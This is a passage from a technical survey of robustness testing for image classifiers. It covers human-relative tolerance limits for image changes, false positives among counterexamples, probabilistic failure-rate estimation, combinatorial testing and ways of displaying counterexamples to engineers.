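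The argument for using human performance as the standard is that a system that detects cars takes over a task from drivers, so it should see at least as well as a driver does. The standard also gives engineers a reason for choosing one limit over another. If a classifier first fails at a haze level of 0.4, engineers can't judge whether that is good or bad until somebody decides how much haze it should withstand. Under this standard, failures that nobody could avoid, such as missing a sign in total haze, don't count against the classifier.

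### Measuring visible change

The level of a transformation is a poor guide to what people see. Brightening a dark photograph may reveal the car in it, while brightening a pale one by the same amount washes the car out. Hu and colleagues instead measure visual change, written Δv, using two existing formulas for image quality. Visual Signal-to-Noise Ratio (VSNR) is infinite if people can't see the change at all. Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It is 1 for a perfect copy, lower for a degraded one and above 1 if the change improves the picture. The definition is:

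Δv = 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1
Δv = 1 − VIF otherwise

A blurred picture with a VIF of 0.3 therefore has a visual change of 0.7. One of Hu and colleagues' altered photographs, of a car, has a visual change of 0.985. They say people have no problem recognising the car, but ResNet-50 gets it wrong.

VIF suits changes such as blur, noise and contrast. It doesn't work for rotation or other geometric changes, as Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in a follow-up study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. Engineers who test for a tilted or moving camera would need a different measure.

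### Two requirements

Hu and colleagues set two requirements, each with its own limit on visual change.

- **Correctness-preservation:** the classifier must be at least as accurate on images changed by up to the limit as it is on unchanged images.
- **Prediction-preservation:** the classifier must keep the labels it gave to the originals, right or wrong. The target is the share of labels it keeps on the least changed images, because even tiny changes can flip a few.

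The second requirement needs no correct labels, so engineers can check it on unlabelled pictures.

A classifier can meet the first requirement and fail the second. In a small example, ResNet-50 correctly labels one of three photographs and two of six brightened copies, so its accuracy stays at a third and it meets the first requirement. It keeps all three original labels on the least changed copies, which sets the target for the second requirement at 100 percent. It fails because it keeps the original label on only five of the six copies. An inaccurate classifier can also meet the first requirement by being equally inaccurate on changed images.

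Both requirements are about averages, so a classifier that meets them can still fail on particular images within the limit. An engineer who finds a counterexample by search can compute its visual change and compare it with the limit. For frost on ImageNet photographs the limit is 0.84, so a counterexample at 0.5 would count as a fault and one at 0.9 would not. This is only a rough test for a single image, because some cars are harder to recognise than others.

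### Where the limits come from

To find these limits, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant then chose "car" or "not car". The short exposure and the noise limit the brain's use of feedback, which makes the comparison with a network fairer. For each transformation, five people judged each of 1,000 changed images and their originals, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Participants gave 80,000 answers across the eight transformations on ImageNet.

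Hu and colleagues then grouped the images by amount of visual change and fitted a smooth curve to people's accuracy. The human-tolerated range ends where a statistical test first detects a drop below people's accuracy on the original images. The researchers used a similar method to find the limit for keeping the same label.

| Transformation | ImageNet, correct label | ImageNet, same label | CIFAR-10, correct label | CIFAR-10, same label |
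|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

By this measure, people could still pick out cars when defocus blur had removed almost all of the visual information, partly because the task was easy. Telling a car from everything else takes less detail than telling a 30 km/h sign from an 80 km/h one, so these limits are probably too generous for a traffic sign classifier.

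The limits also depend on the dataset. The frost limit falls from 0.84 on ImageNet to 0.61 on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are much smaller, and Hu and colleagues say that engineers can't reuse limits across datasets. Within ImageNet, random subsets with 60 percent of the images gave similar curves.

The limits also depend on the size of the experiment. With more answers, the test could detect smaller drops in accuracy, which would tend to lower the limits even if people's eyesight stayed the same. An engineer could avoid this by choosing an acceptable drop in advance, such as two percentage points.

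### Thirteen classifiers against the human limits

None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, but many of the shortfalls on ImageNet were tiny. ResNet-50 correctly classified 99.53 percent of unchanged images and 99.08 percent of images with tolerable Gaussian noise. The gap of 0.45 points has a standard deviation of 0.61 points. To pass with that much uncertainty, the network would have had to score a full point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which is impossible when the clean score is already 99.53 percent. A larger test might have produced a different result.

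The gaps on CIFAR-10 are larger. A network called RLAT fell from 99.4 percent to 91.3 percent under contrast changes that people tolerate.

Hu and colleagues also compared their rankings with those from ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, two standard benchmarks that apply each kind of damage at five fixed strengths. Those strengths often miss part of the range that people tolerate. On JPEG compression, RLAT ranks first of seven on CIFAR-10-C, with 99.1 percent accuracy. Across the range that people tolerate, its accuracy is 94.4 percent, and it ranks fifth for correctness-preservation.

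Another reported gap is doubtful. Hu and colleagues say that a related network, RLATAugMixNoJSD, ranks second for accuracy on compressed images but last for giving them the same labels as the originals. It was right on 99.4 percent of the originals and 96.6 percent of the compressed copies. With only two possible labels, "car" and "not car", it must have kept at least 96 percent of its labels, but the published figure is 93.7 percent. Unless Hu and colleagues counted kept labels in some other way, one of these figures is wrong.

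### How often people accept the new label

Limits on pixel distance don't account for how people see, so a verifier that uses them can return counterexamples whose new labels a person would accept. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues counted these false positives in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025). Their definition lets an expert give an ambiguous image several labels. If a digit could be a 0 or a 6, a counterexample that the classifier labels "6" is a false positive, while one it labels "3" shows a real fault.

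The researchers ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on about 1,000 images for each network and distance. Checking thousands of counterexamples by hand was impractical, so they used an ensemble of other classifiers in place of the expert. They counted a label as acceptable if at least three of nine classifiers chose it on MNIST, or at least four of thirteen on CIFAR-10. By this test, 6.9 percent of the MNIST counterexamples and 1.95 percent of the CIFAR-10 ones were false positives. Each rate matches the counts for a single network. Pooling all the published counts gives about 5.7 percent for MNIST and 3.4 percent for CIFAR-10.

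Afzal and colleagues then checked the counterexamples from those two networks by hand. On MNIST, the ensemble had labeled 48 as false positives, but 13 of them were real faults. It had labeled the other 647 as real faults, but 44 of them were false positives. That gives a total of 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4 percent. The paper reports 12.86 percent, but it also reports that 88.63 percent were real faults, which is consistent with 11.4 percent. On CIFAR-10, the hand check found 35 false positives out of 615, or 5.7 percent. The ensemble is a poor substitute for checking by hand, because it missed more than half of the false positives on MNIST and more than three quarters on CIFAR-10.

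The ensemble was more useful for guiding the verifier. Afzal and colleagues set α,β-CROWN to ignore any label that the ensemble accepted for the original image. For a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, only a change to some other label would count as a counterexample. This cut the false-positive rate on the MNIST network to 3.2 percent. But the number of images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993, because most of the ambiguous digits also had a real counterexample within the same distance.

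People accept more of the new labels on photographs, which often show several things. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, used a gradient search to change images from 20 ImageNet classes, cutting a network's accuracy from 77 to 8 percent. They showed each changed image to five people and asked whether the network's new label was "relevant". At least four of the five said yes for 22 percent of the images.

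This question is easier to answer yes to than "Is this the right label?". In one case the network relabelled a jeep with a red cross on it as an ambulance. Stock and Cisse also asked about the network's ordinary mistakes on unchanged images, and people accepted about 58 percent of those labels. People accepted a much smaller share of the labels the search produced, so most of those were real errors.

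When Stock and Cisse showed only the parts of each image that best supported the new label, acceptance rose from 22 to 31 percent. Cropping an image can make a wrong label look reasonable, so people who judge counterexamples should see the whole image.

### Counterexamples to robust classifiers

Changes that fool a robust classifier are more likely to fool people too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that correctly labeled 73.7 percent of 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 changed images that the classifier got wrong.

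An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39 percent of these, most raters chose the same wrong label as the classifier, because the change had made the image look like that class. The rest did not clearly show anything. Leaving out the invalid images raises the classifier's score from 73.7 to 79.5 percent.

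Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would label about 90 percent of all 10,000 changed images correctly, assuming they correctly label every image that the classifier did. If so, a perfect score on this benchmark would require agreeing with labels that no longer fit some of the pictures. But the estimate relies on three raters from the research team. Those raters also misclassified more than one in ten of the same pictures before they were changed, so some of the changed images they got wrong may have been poor photographs to begin with.

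### How good are people, and does it matter?

The car experiment had only two possible answers. Shen and colleagues used 16 classes, 14 kinds of image damage and 7,718 participants, again with exposures of 200 milliseconds. They plotted accuracy against visual change for people and for each model, and computed two scores from the areas under the curves:

HMRI = 1 − (area where people lead) / (area under the human curve)
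MRSI = (area where the model leads) / (area under the model's curve)

The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) is 1 if the model never does worse than people. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is above 0 if the model does better anywhere. Suppose people score 90 percent over the lower half of the range and 50 percent over the upper half, while a model scores 80 and 60. Both average 70 percent, so comparing averages would not show that people do better on the clearer images. The model's HMRI is 1 − 0.05/0.70, or 0.93, and its MRSI is 0.05/0.70, or 0.07.

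No model matched human accuracy across the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur. The three best models beat people in heavy Gaussian noise, at visual changes above about 0.85. Different kinds of noise affected people almost equally, but at high noise levels models performed better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. Engineers can therefore reuse human results for similar kinds of damage, but they still have to test the classifier on each kind.

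Models did better in a laboratory study a year later. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models on six artificial distortions, chosen because models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Nineteen people viewed each image for 2.5 seconds and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The best models clearly beat the best person when stickers or geometric shapes covered parts of the picture, and when its brightness varied in a checkerboard pattern. The best models and the best person were about level on the other three distortions, although people beat every model on the strongest version of one, which broke the image into vertical lines.

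The longer viewing time can't explain why the models did better in this study, since it should have helped the people. The study used different distortions and models, and it compared people with the best of many models for each distortion. A classifier therefore can't be judged against a single level of human performance. The models also tended to make different mistakes from people, so a person and a model with equal accuracy wouldn't necessarily fail on the same images.

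A human standard can also be too low. A camera system sold to help drivers in fog has to work when the driver can't see, so its failures in those conditions should count. A brief glimpse is also a weak standard for a system that checks X-rays, because a radiologist can study the image for minutes. The range of changes people tolerate works best as a minimum, measured with viewing times and tasks that match the job.

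### When the label should have changed

A classifier that always answers "cat" has no counterexamples among the cat pictures it gets right, because no change can alter its answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use such a constant classifier to illustrate the opposite fault, where a picture changes enough for people to relabel it but the classifier keeps the old label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the idea and called such pictures invariance-based adversarial examples.

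Searches for the smallest change that alters the label can't find this fault, and training against their counterexamples can make it worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues explain why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Suppose a change of size 4 makes a handwritten 3 look like a 5 to people, while a different change of size 6 leaves it a clear 3. No single distance is right for both images, because a classifier that keeps the label "3" for every change up to size 6 gets the 5 wrong, and one that is robust only up to size 3 may get the clear 3 wrong.

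A better measure of distance would solve this if it always placed images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

For each MNIST digit tested, an automatic method found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards that image within a fixed pixel distance. A change succeeded if more than 70 percent of the human raters agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37 percent of the digits, and changes made by hand succeeded on 88 percent.

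A proof showed that one network would keep the correct original label on 87 percent of test images under any change within that limit. The network agreed with people on only 60 percent of the digits changed automatically and 12 percent of those changed by hand. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original labels even where people no longer considered them correct.

The limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could withstand such large changes. The deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest the problem now affects CIFAR-10 as well. A classifier that kept the original label on those images would be marked correct on the benchmark even though it disagreed with most of the people.

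Engineers can train against both faults. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) recommends training on both kinds of example at once, because training on one kind and then the other works less well. It uses human labels for the changed digits because the earlier automatic method mislabeled some of them.

Robustness to small pixel changes brings some agreement with people. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people were better at recognising the varied images that a network treated as equivalent when the network was robust than when it was ordinary, though some of the robust network's groupings still made sense to no other observer. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this agreement more severely in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). They generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet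 classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted.

The four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people 49 to 51 percent of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86 percent of the time. The design forces the classifiers' average to be 50 percent, because when two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them matches each person. The test could still have shown that one classifier was closer to people than the others, but it didn't.

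Seventeen other robust classifiers give a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that classifiers with higher robust accuracy agreed with people more often.

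## Measuring how often failures occur instead of how near they are

Someone who runs a traffic camera wants to know how many signs it will misread in a year. The nearest counterexample to a photograph is only one failure, and finding it doesn't show how many others there are or how often the camera will encounter them. Scher and Trügler therefore measure robustness as the probability that a label stays the same under the disturbances expected in use.

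A classifier can fail in use even when the average smallest change that fools it is larger than any change it will meet. Suppose the smallest haze levels that fool it on three images are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the haze in use is equally likely to have any level from 0 to 0.4. The average limit is 0.5, which is thicker than any haze the camera will meet. But the classifier gets the first image wrong whenever the haze exceeds 0.2, which is half the time, and it never gets the other two wrong. The expected failure rate is (½ + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/6, or about 17 percent.

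This calculation assumes that an image stays misclassified at every level above its limit. Paterson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 truck violates this assumption, because its errors begin at 0.0723, stop by 0.18 and resume at 0.365. If haze levels are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, the calculation gives a failure rate of 82 percent for this image. The real rate is between 28 and 36 percent, if the label changes only where the tests showed it changing. Using 0.365, the limit from the halving search, gives 9 percent. A proven smallest level therefore gives an upper bound on the failure rate, while a level from a search can give a rate that is too high or too low.

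### Why distance is the wrong measure of natural change

Scher and Trügler start from an input x and a distribution p of the disturbances r that might affect it. The distribution can differ from one input to the next, since a temperature sensor may be noisier in the cold. The probability that the label changes is

P = ∫ L(x, r) p(r) dr

where L is 1 if the classifier gives x + r a different label from x, and 0 otherwise. Robustness is 1 − P. (The published formula also divides by the integral of L, apparently a misprint, because the result would no longer be a probability.) *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) interprets this kind of figure as a long-run frequency, the share of an endless series of random disturbances that leave the label unchanged.

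Distance to the decision boundary can't substitute for the failure rate, because the failure rate also depends on the boundary's shape. Suppose a classifier accepts an input only if both of its measurements are above zero, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The input (1, 10) is at distance 1 from the boundary, and its label has a 16 percent chance of changing. The input (1, 1) is also at distance 1, but an error in either measurement can change its label, so the probability is 1 − 0.84² = 29 percent. With ten such measurements, all equal to 1, the distance would still be 1, but the probability would be 82 percent.

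Distance also doesn't depend on how likely each disturbance is. If the first measurement's error had a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability of failure at (1, 10) would drop to 2.3 percent, but the distance would stay the same. Replacing distance with the likelihood of the disturbance that leads to the nearest counterexample would account for the smaller error but not for the corner, because the nearest counterexamples to (1, 10) and (1, 1) are equally likely. Distance determines the probability, however, when the boundary is straight and the noise is the same in every direction, as it might be for the two-pixel classifier.

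Scher and Trügler tested their measure on a network that predicts whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria will be below 10 km. The network takes ten weather variables as input, and the weather dataset supplies ten alternative versions of each hour, so they could estimate the uncertainty for each prediction separately. Many predictions were almost certain to stay the same, and none was more likely than not to change. DeepFool's distances could not have shown either result. The two measures also ranked some inputs differently on two standard datasets. None of these tests used images. Their measure also records only whether a label changes, so a classifier that is consistently wrong scores well.

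### Estimating the rate from random tests

The simplest way to estimate the failure rate is to draw disturbances at random and count how many change a correct label. If 20 of 1,000 do, the estimate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.9 percent.

Even when no test fails, the number of tests puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance that N tests all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. At a rate of 1 percent, 300 tests would all succeed only 4.9 percent of the time, so 300 successes show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

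The margin of error in a sampled failure rate depends on the rate and the number of tests, however many pixels each image has. Scher and Trügler therefore seem too pessimistic when they consider sampling suitable only for inputs with few dimensions because nobody can explore the whole space around an image of thousands of pixels. The harder problem with images is describing the disturbances realistically.

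*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees based on random sampling for networks that label every pixel of a street scene or medical scan. Each guarantee has two levels: coverage, the share of disturbed images it holds for, and confidence, the chance that the random sample was good enough to support it. In the example with 300 tests, these are 99 and 95 percent. If each of 100,000 pixels had a separate guarantee, the small chances of error would add up, so Hashemi and colleagues bound all of the network's outputs together. The guarantee holds only for the distribution they sampled.

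### Failures too rare for random tests

For rarer failures, *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted multi-level splitting, which approaches the failures in stages.

1. Draw 10,000 disturbed inputs. For each, record how far the best wrong label's score is ahead of the correct label's. This lead is usually negative.
2. Keep the tenth of the inputs with the highest leads. The lowest lead among them becomes the threshold.
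3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero, where the label changes.

Each full round multiplies the estimate by one tenth. If six rounds pass and the classifier then mislabels 40 percent of the inputs, the failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or four in ten million.

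Webb and colleagues checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of the 500 properties of this network already settled by verification, 172 had counterexamples. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling with ten billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed eight. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, the estimates from splitting and plain sampling agreed wherever failures were common enough for both methods to measure.

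The method stops when the estimate drops below a chosen minimum, which was e⁻²⁵⁰ (about 10⁻¹⁰⁹) in one experiment. An estimate this small applies only to the assumed noise. In a real camera, the risk of a disturbance that nobody modelled would be far greater.

When a few parameters describe the conditions, importance sampling is an alternative. It tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then corrects for the excess. Suppose haze above 0.5 occurs 1 percent of the time, but 500 of 1,000 tests use it. If 200 of those 500 fail and none of the others do, the failure rate in use is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4 percent.

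Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, applied this idea to a network that detects runways in a flight simulator. They varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and fitted a smooth surface that predicts where the network will miss the runway. They used three rules to choose the next tests: pick conditions where the surface was most uncertain, conditions at the predicted edge of the failing region, and likely conditions inside that region.

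Of 999 simulator runs, 571 were failures, and the estimated failure rate in use was 0.58 percent. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures in as many runs, with a 99 percent interval from roughly zero to 1.2 percent. But the estimate comes from the fitted surface, so any error in the surface affects it. It also depends on assumed flying habits, such as an approach angle that averages 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. Moss and colleagues emphasise this dependence and recommend learning the distribution from flight records.

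Verifiers can also help estimate how often failures occur. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose computing a region that contains every possible failure, then using importance sampling to estimate how much of the region's probability belongs to real failures. They argue that requiring robustness against every possible input is too strict for practical networks, and require only that a network be robust with a stated probability.

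### Predicting combinations from pairs

A camera image may have blur, glare and poor contrast at the same time. If each transformation has six severity levels, including zero, three transformations give 216 combinations and four give 1,296. The testing tool *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) runs only the combinations with at most two active transformations, which is 91 of the 216 or 171 of the 1,296, and predicts the results for the rest.

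If the transformations acted independently, multiplying a classifier's scores under each one would give its score under all of them. A classifier that scores 90, 80 and 70 percent under three separate changes would score 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent, under all three. But the rule as Arif and colleagues state it counts ordinary mistakes three times. Their driving-scene model scores 82.2 percent on unchanged images, so the rule would predict 56 percent for three changes that have no effect. Dividing each score by the score on unchanged images would correct this. Real changes also interact. A lane detector may cope with fog and with motion blur separately but fail when both are present. TestifAI therefore learns the interactions with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

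Arif and colleagues tested it on four image tasks and one text task. They report an overall error of less than 7 percent, and more than 90 percent of the predictions for individual settings were within 10 percentage points of the measured score. The second figure includes the settings used for training, so it overstates accuracy on new ones. For the group of settings with all three changes at severity 3 or higher, none of which were used for training, the largest error in the average score was 10.9 points. The predictions are accurate enough to help an engineer decide where to test further, but not to confirm that a classifier meets a 95 percent requirement.

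For CIFAR-10, the full set of three-way tests takes 2.16 million classifier runs, while TestifAI needs about 900,000, or 58 percent fewer. Stopping each test once its score settles increases the reduction to between 62 and 83 percent on the image tasks. Choosing the simple settings first also gave better predictions than training on the same number of settings chosen at random.

The tool can miss an interaction that appears only when three changes occur together. Arif and colleagues suggest running a few three-way tests if engineers suspect such an interaction. Some combinations also make pictures unrecognisable, and an automatic realism score was the same for a CIFAR-10 image that people could identify and one they could not.

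TestifAI's average gives every setting equal weight, so severe blur with severe glare counts as much as a slight change in brightness. To turn the average into an expected failure rate, an engineer has to weight each setting by how often it occurs.

### Replies from the worst-case side

The usual objection is that nobody knows those weights. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, accept this and train a noise generator to look for the distribution, within a permitted set, that makes the classifier fail most often. They tested a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16/255 in any colour value. It kept the correct label 97 percent of the time under uniform noise and 76 percent under the learned noise, while AutoAttack found a counterexample for every image.

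The failure rate is therefore about 3, 24 or 100 percent, depending on the assumption. Wang and colleagues prove that the true minimum over a set of distributions lies between the worst case and the result for any one distribution in the set. If the set is unrestricted, the minimum equals the worst case, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single counterexample.

These estimates can overstate robustness to the worst-case noise that the theory describes. Noise that can depend on both the image and its label includes all noise that depends on the label alone, so the worst case should do at least as much damage. Yet the network kept 76 percent of its labels under noise that could depend on both and 65 percent under noise that depended only on the label, so the first search had missed a worse distribution.

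A failure rate under random noise has little value against an attacker, who will choose a counterexample deliberately. Webb and colleagues concede that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more in that case, and that their method could miss counterexamples that occupy an extremely small region.

Rare failures can also matter without an attacker. If a classifier fails on one image in ten million, and 1,000 vehicles each process ten images a second, the fleet will process 36 million images an hour and average between three and four failures. If one kind of failure sends a car through a stop sign, it could matter more than thousands of harmless mistakes. An engineer can multiply each failure's probability by the harm it would cause, but only for failures that somebody has found, and worst-case searches are good at finding them.

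Another argument for focusing on worst cases comes from training. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models. In most cases, training against worst-case examples also improved robustness to random noise, while training for random noise did not give the same protection against worst cases. But worst-case training lowered accuracy on unchanged images. For a camera used mostly in clear weather, those extra mistakes could outnumber the failures the training prevents.

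### Combining limits with weather records

For a single transformation such as haze, an engineer doesn't have to choose between the two approaches. The smallest levels for a test set give the robustness curve ρ(ε), and weather records give the density p(ε) of each haze level in use. If images stay misclassified above their limits, then

expected failure rate = ∫ (1 − ρ(ε)) p(ε) dε

In the three-image example, the curve is at 100 percent for haze below 0.2 and at 67 percent from there to 0.4. Haze is equally likely to fall in either range, so the failure rate is ½ × 0 + ½ × ⅓ = 1/6, as before. If the camera moves to a place where haze is uniform from 0 to 1, the same limits give a failure rate of 50 percent without any new tests.

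Even partial knowledge of the weather puts a limit on the failure rate. If the engineer knows only that haze never exceeds 0.4, the least favourable case is constant haze of 0.4, which gives a failure rate of 1/3, the worst-case result at that level. If records also show that the average haze is at most 0.05, then haze can reach 0.2 no more than a quarter of the time, and the failure rate is at most 1/12, or about 8 percent.

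The formula also assumes that haze is equally likely for every image. If the sign in the first image stands on a stretch of road where the haze is always above 0.2, the classifier misreads it every time, and the failure rate across the three images rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Regional weather records would not show this, so the engineer needs records from where the signs stand.

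## What engineers can and cannot read from the pictures

An engineer can learn from a failure rate how often a classifier will go wrong, but not what the misclassified pictures look like. Paterson and colleagues designed DeepCert to supply those pictures too. They expect experts to use them to judge a classifier against normal operating conditions, but did not test this with any experts. Whether it works probably depends on which pictures the engineer sees and what information the display includes about them.

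### Pairs, strips, panels and plots

The simplest display puts the original beside the counterexample. This works well for haze, because the engineer can see how thick it has become. It is nearly useless for the smallest pixel changes. If no colour value changes by more than 8/255, the two pictures look alike, and the engineer learns only that their labels differ.

Researchers often add a third picture showing the amplified difference between the original and the counterexample. Multiplying a difference of 8/255 by 16 raises it to about half the range from black to white, which makes the pattern visible. A reader who doesn't know the factor may mistake the bright speckles for severe damage, so the display should include the factor.

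A strip shows one image at rising levels, with the classifier's label under each copy. Unlike a pair, it can reveal errors that appear at one level and disappear at a higher one. For example, the classifier labels one CIFAR-10 truck "automobile" in light haze and "truck" again in thicker haze. A strip with steps of 0.05 would show this, but one with steps of 0.25 would miss those first errors.

*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents Perturber, a web tool that replaces the strip with sliders. It renders a three-dimensional dog or vehicle and lets the user vary more than 20 properties of the scene, including the lighting, background and camera angle. The labels and scores of two networks update as the user moves a slider.

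Each of these displays covers one image. For a whole classifier, DeepCert provides a panel with one image per class and a plot of the levels at which individual images fail.

### DeepCert's panel of class averages

The published panel covers 3A, the speed-limit network that was most accurate on clear images. The top row has one sign from each of the seven classes. The bottom row shows the same signs in haze, each at the average level that makes 3A misclassify signs of that class. Paterson and colleagues call the bottom row counterexamples, but a class average may be too low to change 3A's label for the sign shown.

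Their results for a simpler network, 1B, show how easily this can happen. For six 70 km/h signs, the smallest haze levels that fool 1B are 0.225, 0.525, 0.654, 0.713, 0.752 and 0.810, and a verifier confirmed all six. The average is 0.613, and at that level 1B still labels four of the six signs correctly. A panel that showed one of those four at the average haze level would present an image as a counterexample even though the network classifies it correctly. Readers also couldn't tell from the panel that another sign fails at little more than a third of the displayed level.

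Averages hide small groups of weak images especially well. Suppose that 650 of the 660 test images of 70 km/h signs fail at a haze level of 0.75 and the other 10 fail at 0.05. The average is 0.74, and a picture with that much haze would look the same as one at 0.75. A plot of the level at which each image fails would show the 10 weak images far below the rest.

That is how Paterson and colleagues found the 70 km/h signs that network 3B misreads in light haze. The panel could not have shown them even with better pictures, because it covers network 3A, which reads those signs correctly. An engineer choosing between networks needs the plot for each one.

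The 50 km/h class is misleading in a different way. The network labels a blank picture "50 km/h", so the almost solid colour of the hazed sign doesn't show that the network can recognise the sign in nearly any haze.

This default label affects the other six classes too, because every sign in them must fail at some haze level, however well the network recognises it. With a different haze colour, the default might be "80 km/h", and that class would look immune. Engineers can check for this by classifying a blank picture before they read the panel, and by printing the new label under each counterexample.

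A better panel would show two signs per class, the one with the median limit and the weakest one, which has the lowest limit. Each would be hazed to its own limit, so every picture in the bottom row would be a real counterexample.

### Why the smallest pixel change looks like noise

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome. Outside computer vision, this can explain a decision well. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. A smallest-change counterexample fits the same definition, but the smallest edit to a picture of a bird usually spreads faint speckle over the whole picture rather than altering the bird itself.

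Elliott and colleagues discuss two reasons, one of which is the number of pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. If a linear classifier gives these numbers weights that average 0.01 in size, changing each number by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by about 5.9, although no pixel visibly changes.

The other reason is depth. Each layer of a network can enlarge a change it receives from the previous layer, and ten layers that each double the change would multiply it by 1,024. A search for the smallest change therefore tends to find the patterns the network amplifies most, whether or not they mean anything to a person.

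The amplified difference is then little more than a picture of the gradient. It shows where the score is most sensitive, which is not the same as what led the network to its label. The picture also depends on the norm used to measure the change. For the two-pixel classifier from the first section, the smallest ℓ∞ change darkens both pixels equally, while the smallest ℓ1 change falls mostly on the second. Two engineers who used different norms to study the same failure could therefore disagree about which pixel matters.

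### Changes that people can interpret

Elliott and colleagues try to get a meaningful picture by making amplified changes expensive. Their search minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σₗ ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

where M is the original label's lead over its closest rival, T is a negative target for that lead, and Cₗ is the output of layer l. The last term is the ordinary pixel distance. The middle term penalises any change that grows large inside the network, and in most of their experiments it has 10,000 times the weight of the last.

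The resulting changes are still invisible, but they are larger and concentrate on objects. Their size is only an upper bound on the smallest change, partly because of the extra penalty and partly because T is usually −2, which pushes the picture past the decision boundary until another label leads by two points.

Elliott and colleagues found a modest benefit. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, they drew a box around the main highlighted region and counted an error if that box overlapped too little with the true box around the object. The extra penalty lowered the error rate from 46 to 43 percent, but they had used half of those photographs to choose which layers to penalise.

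This test also assumes that a good explanation highlights the object. For a photograph of a tricycle, the method highlighted the children nearby, which Elliott and colleagues list as a failure. But if the network recognises tricycles partly by the children around them, the highlight is correct and useful to an engineer.

Generated counterfactual images contain changes that anyone can see. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) edits whole objects in street scenes that a classifier labels "Stop" or "Move".

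1. Find a real image with the other label whose objects are as similar as possible to those in the original.
2. List the cheapest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one set of objects into the other. The cost of each edit comes from distances between words in WordNet, a database of word meanings.
3. Make the edits one at a time with an image generator, and stop when the label changes.

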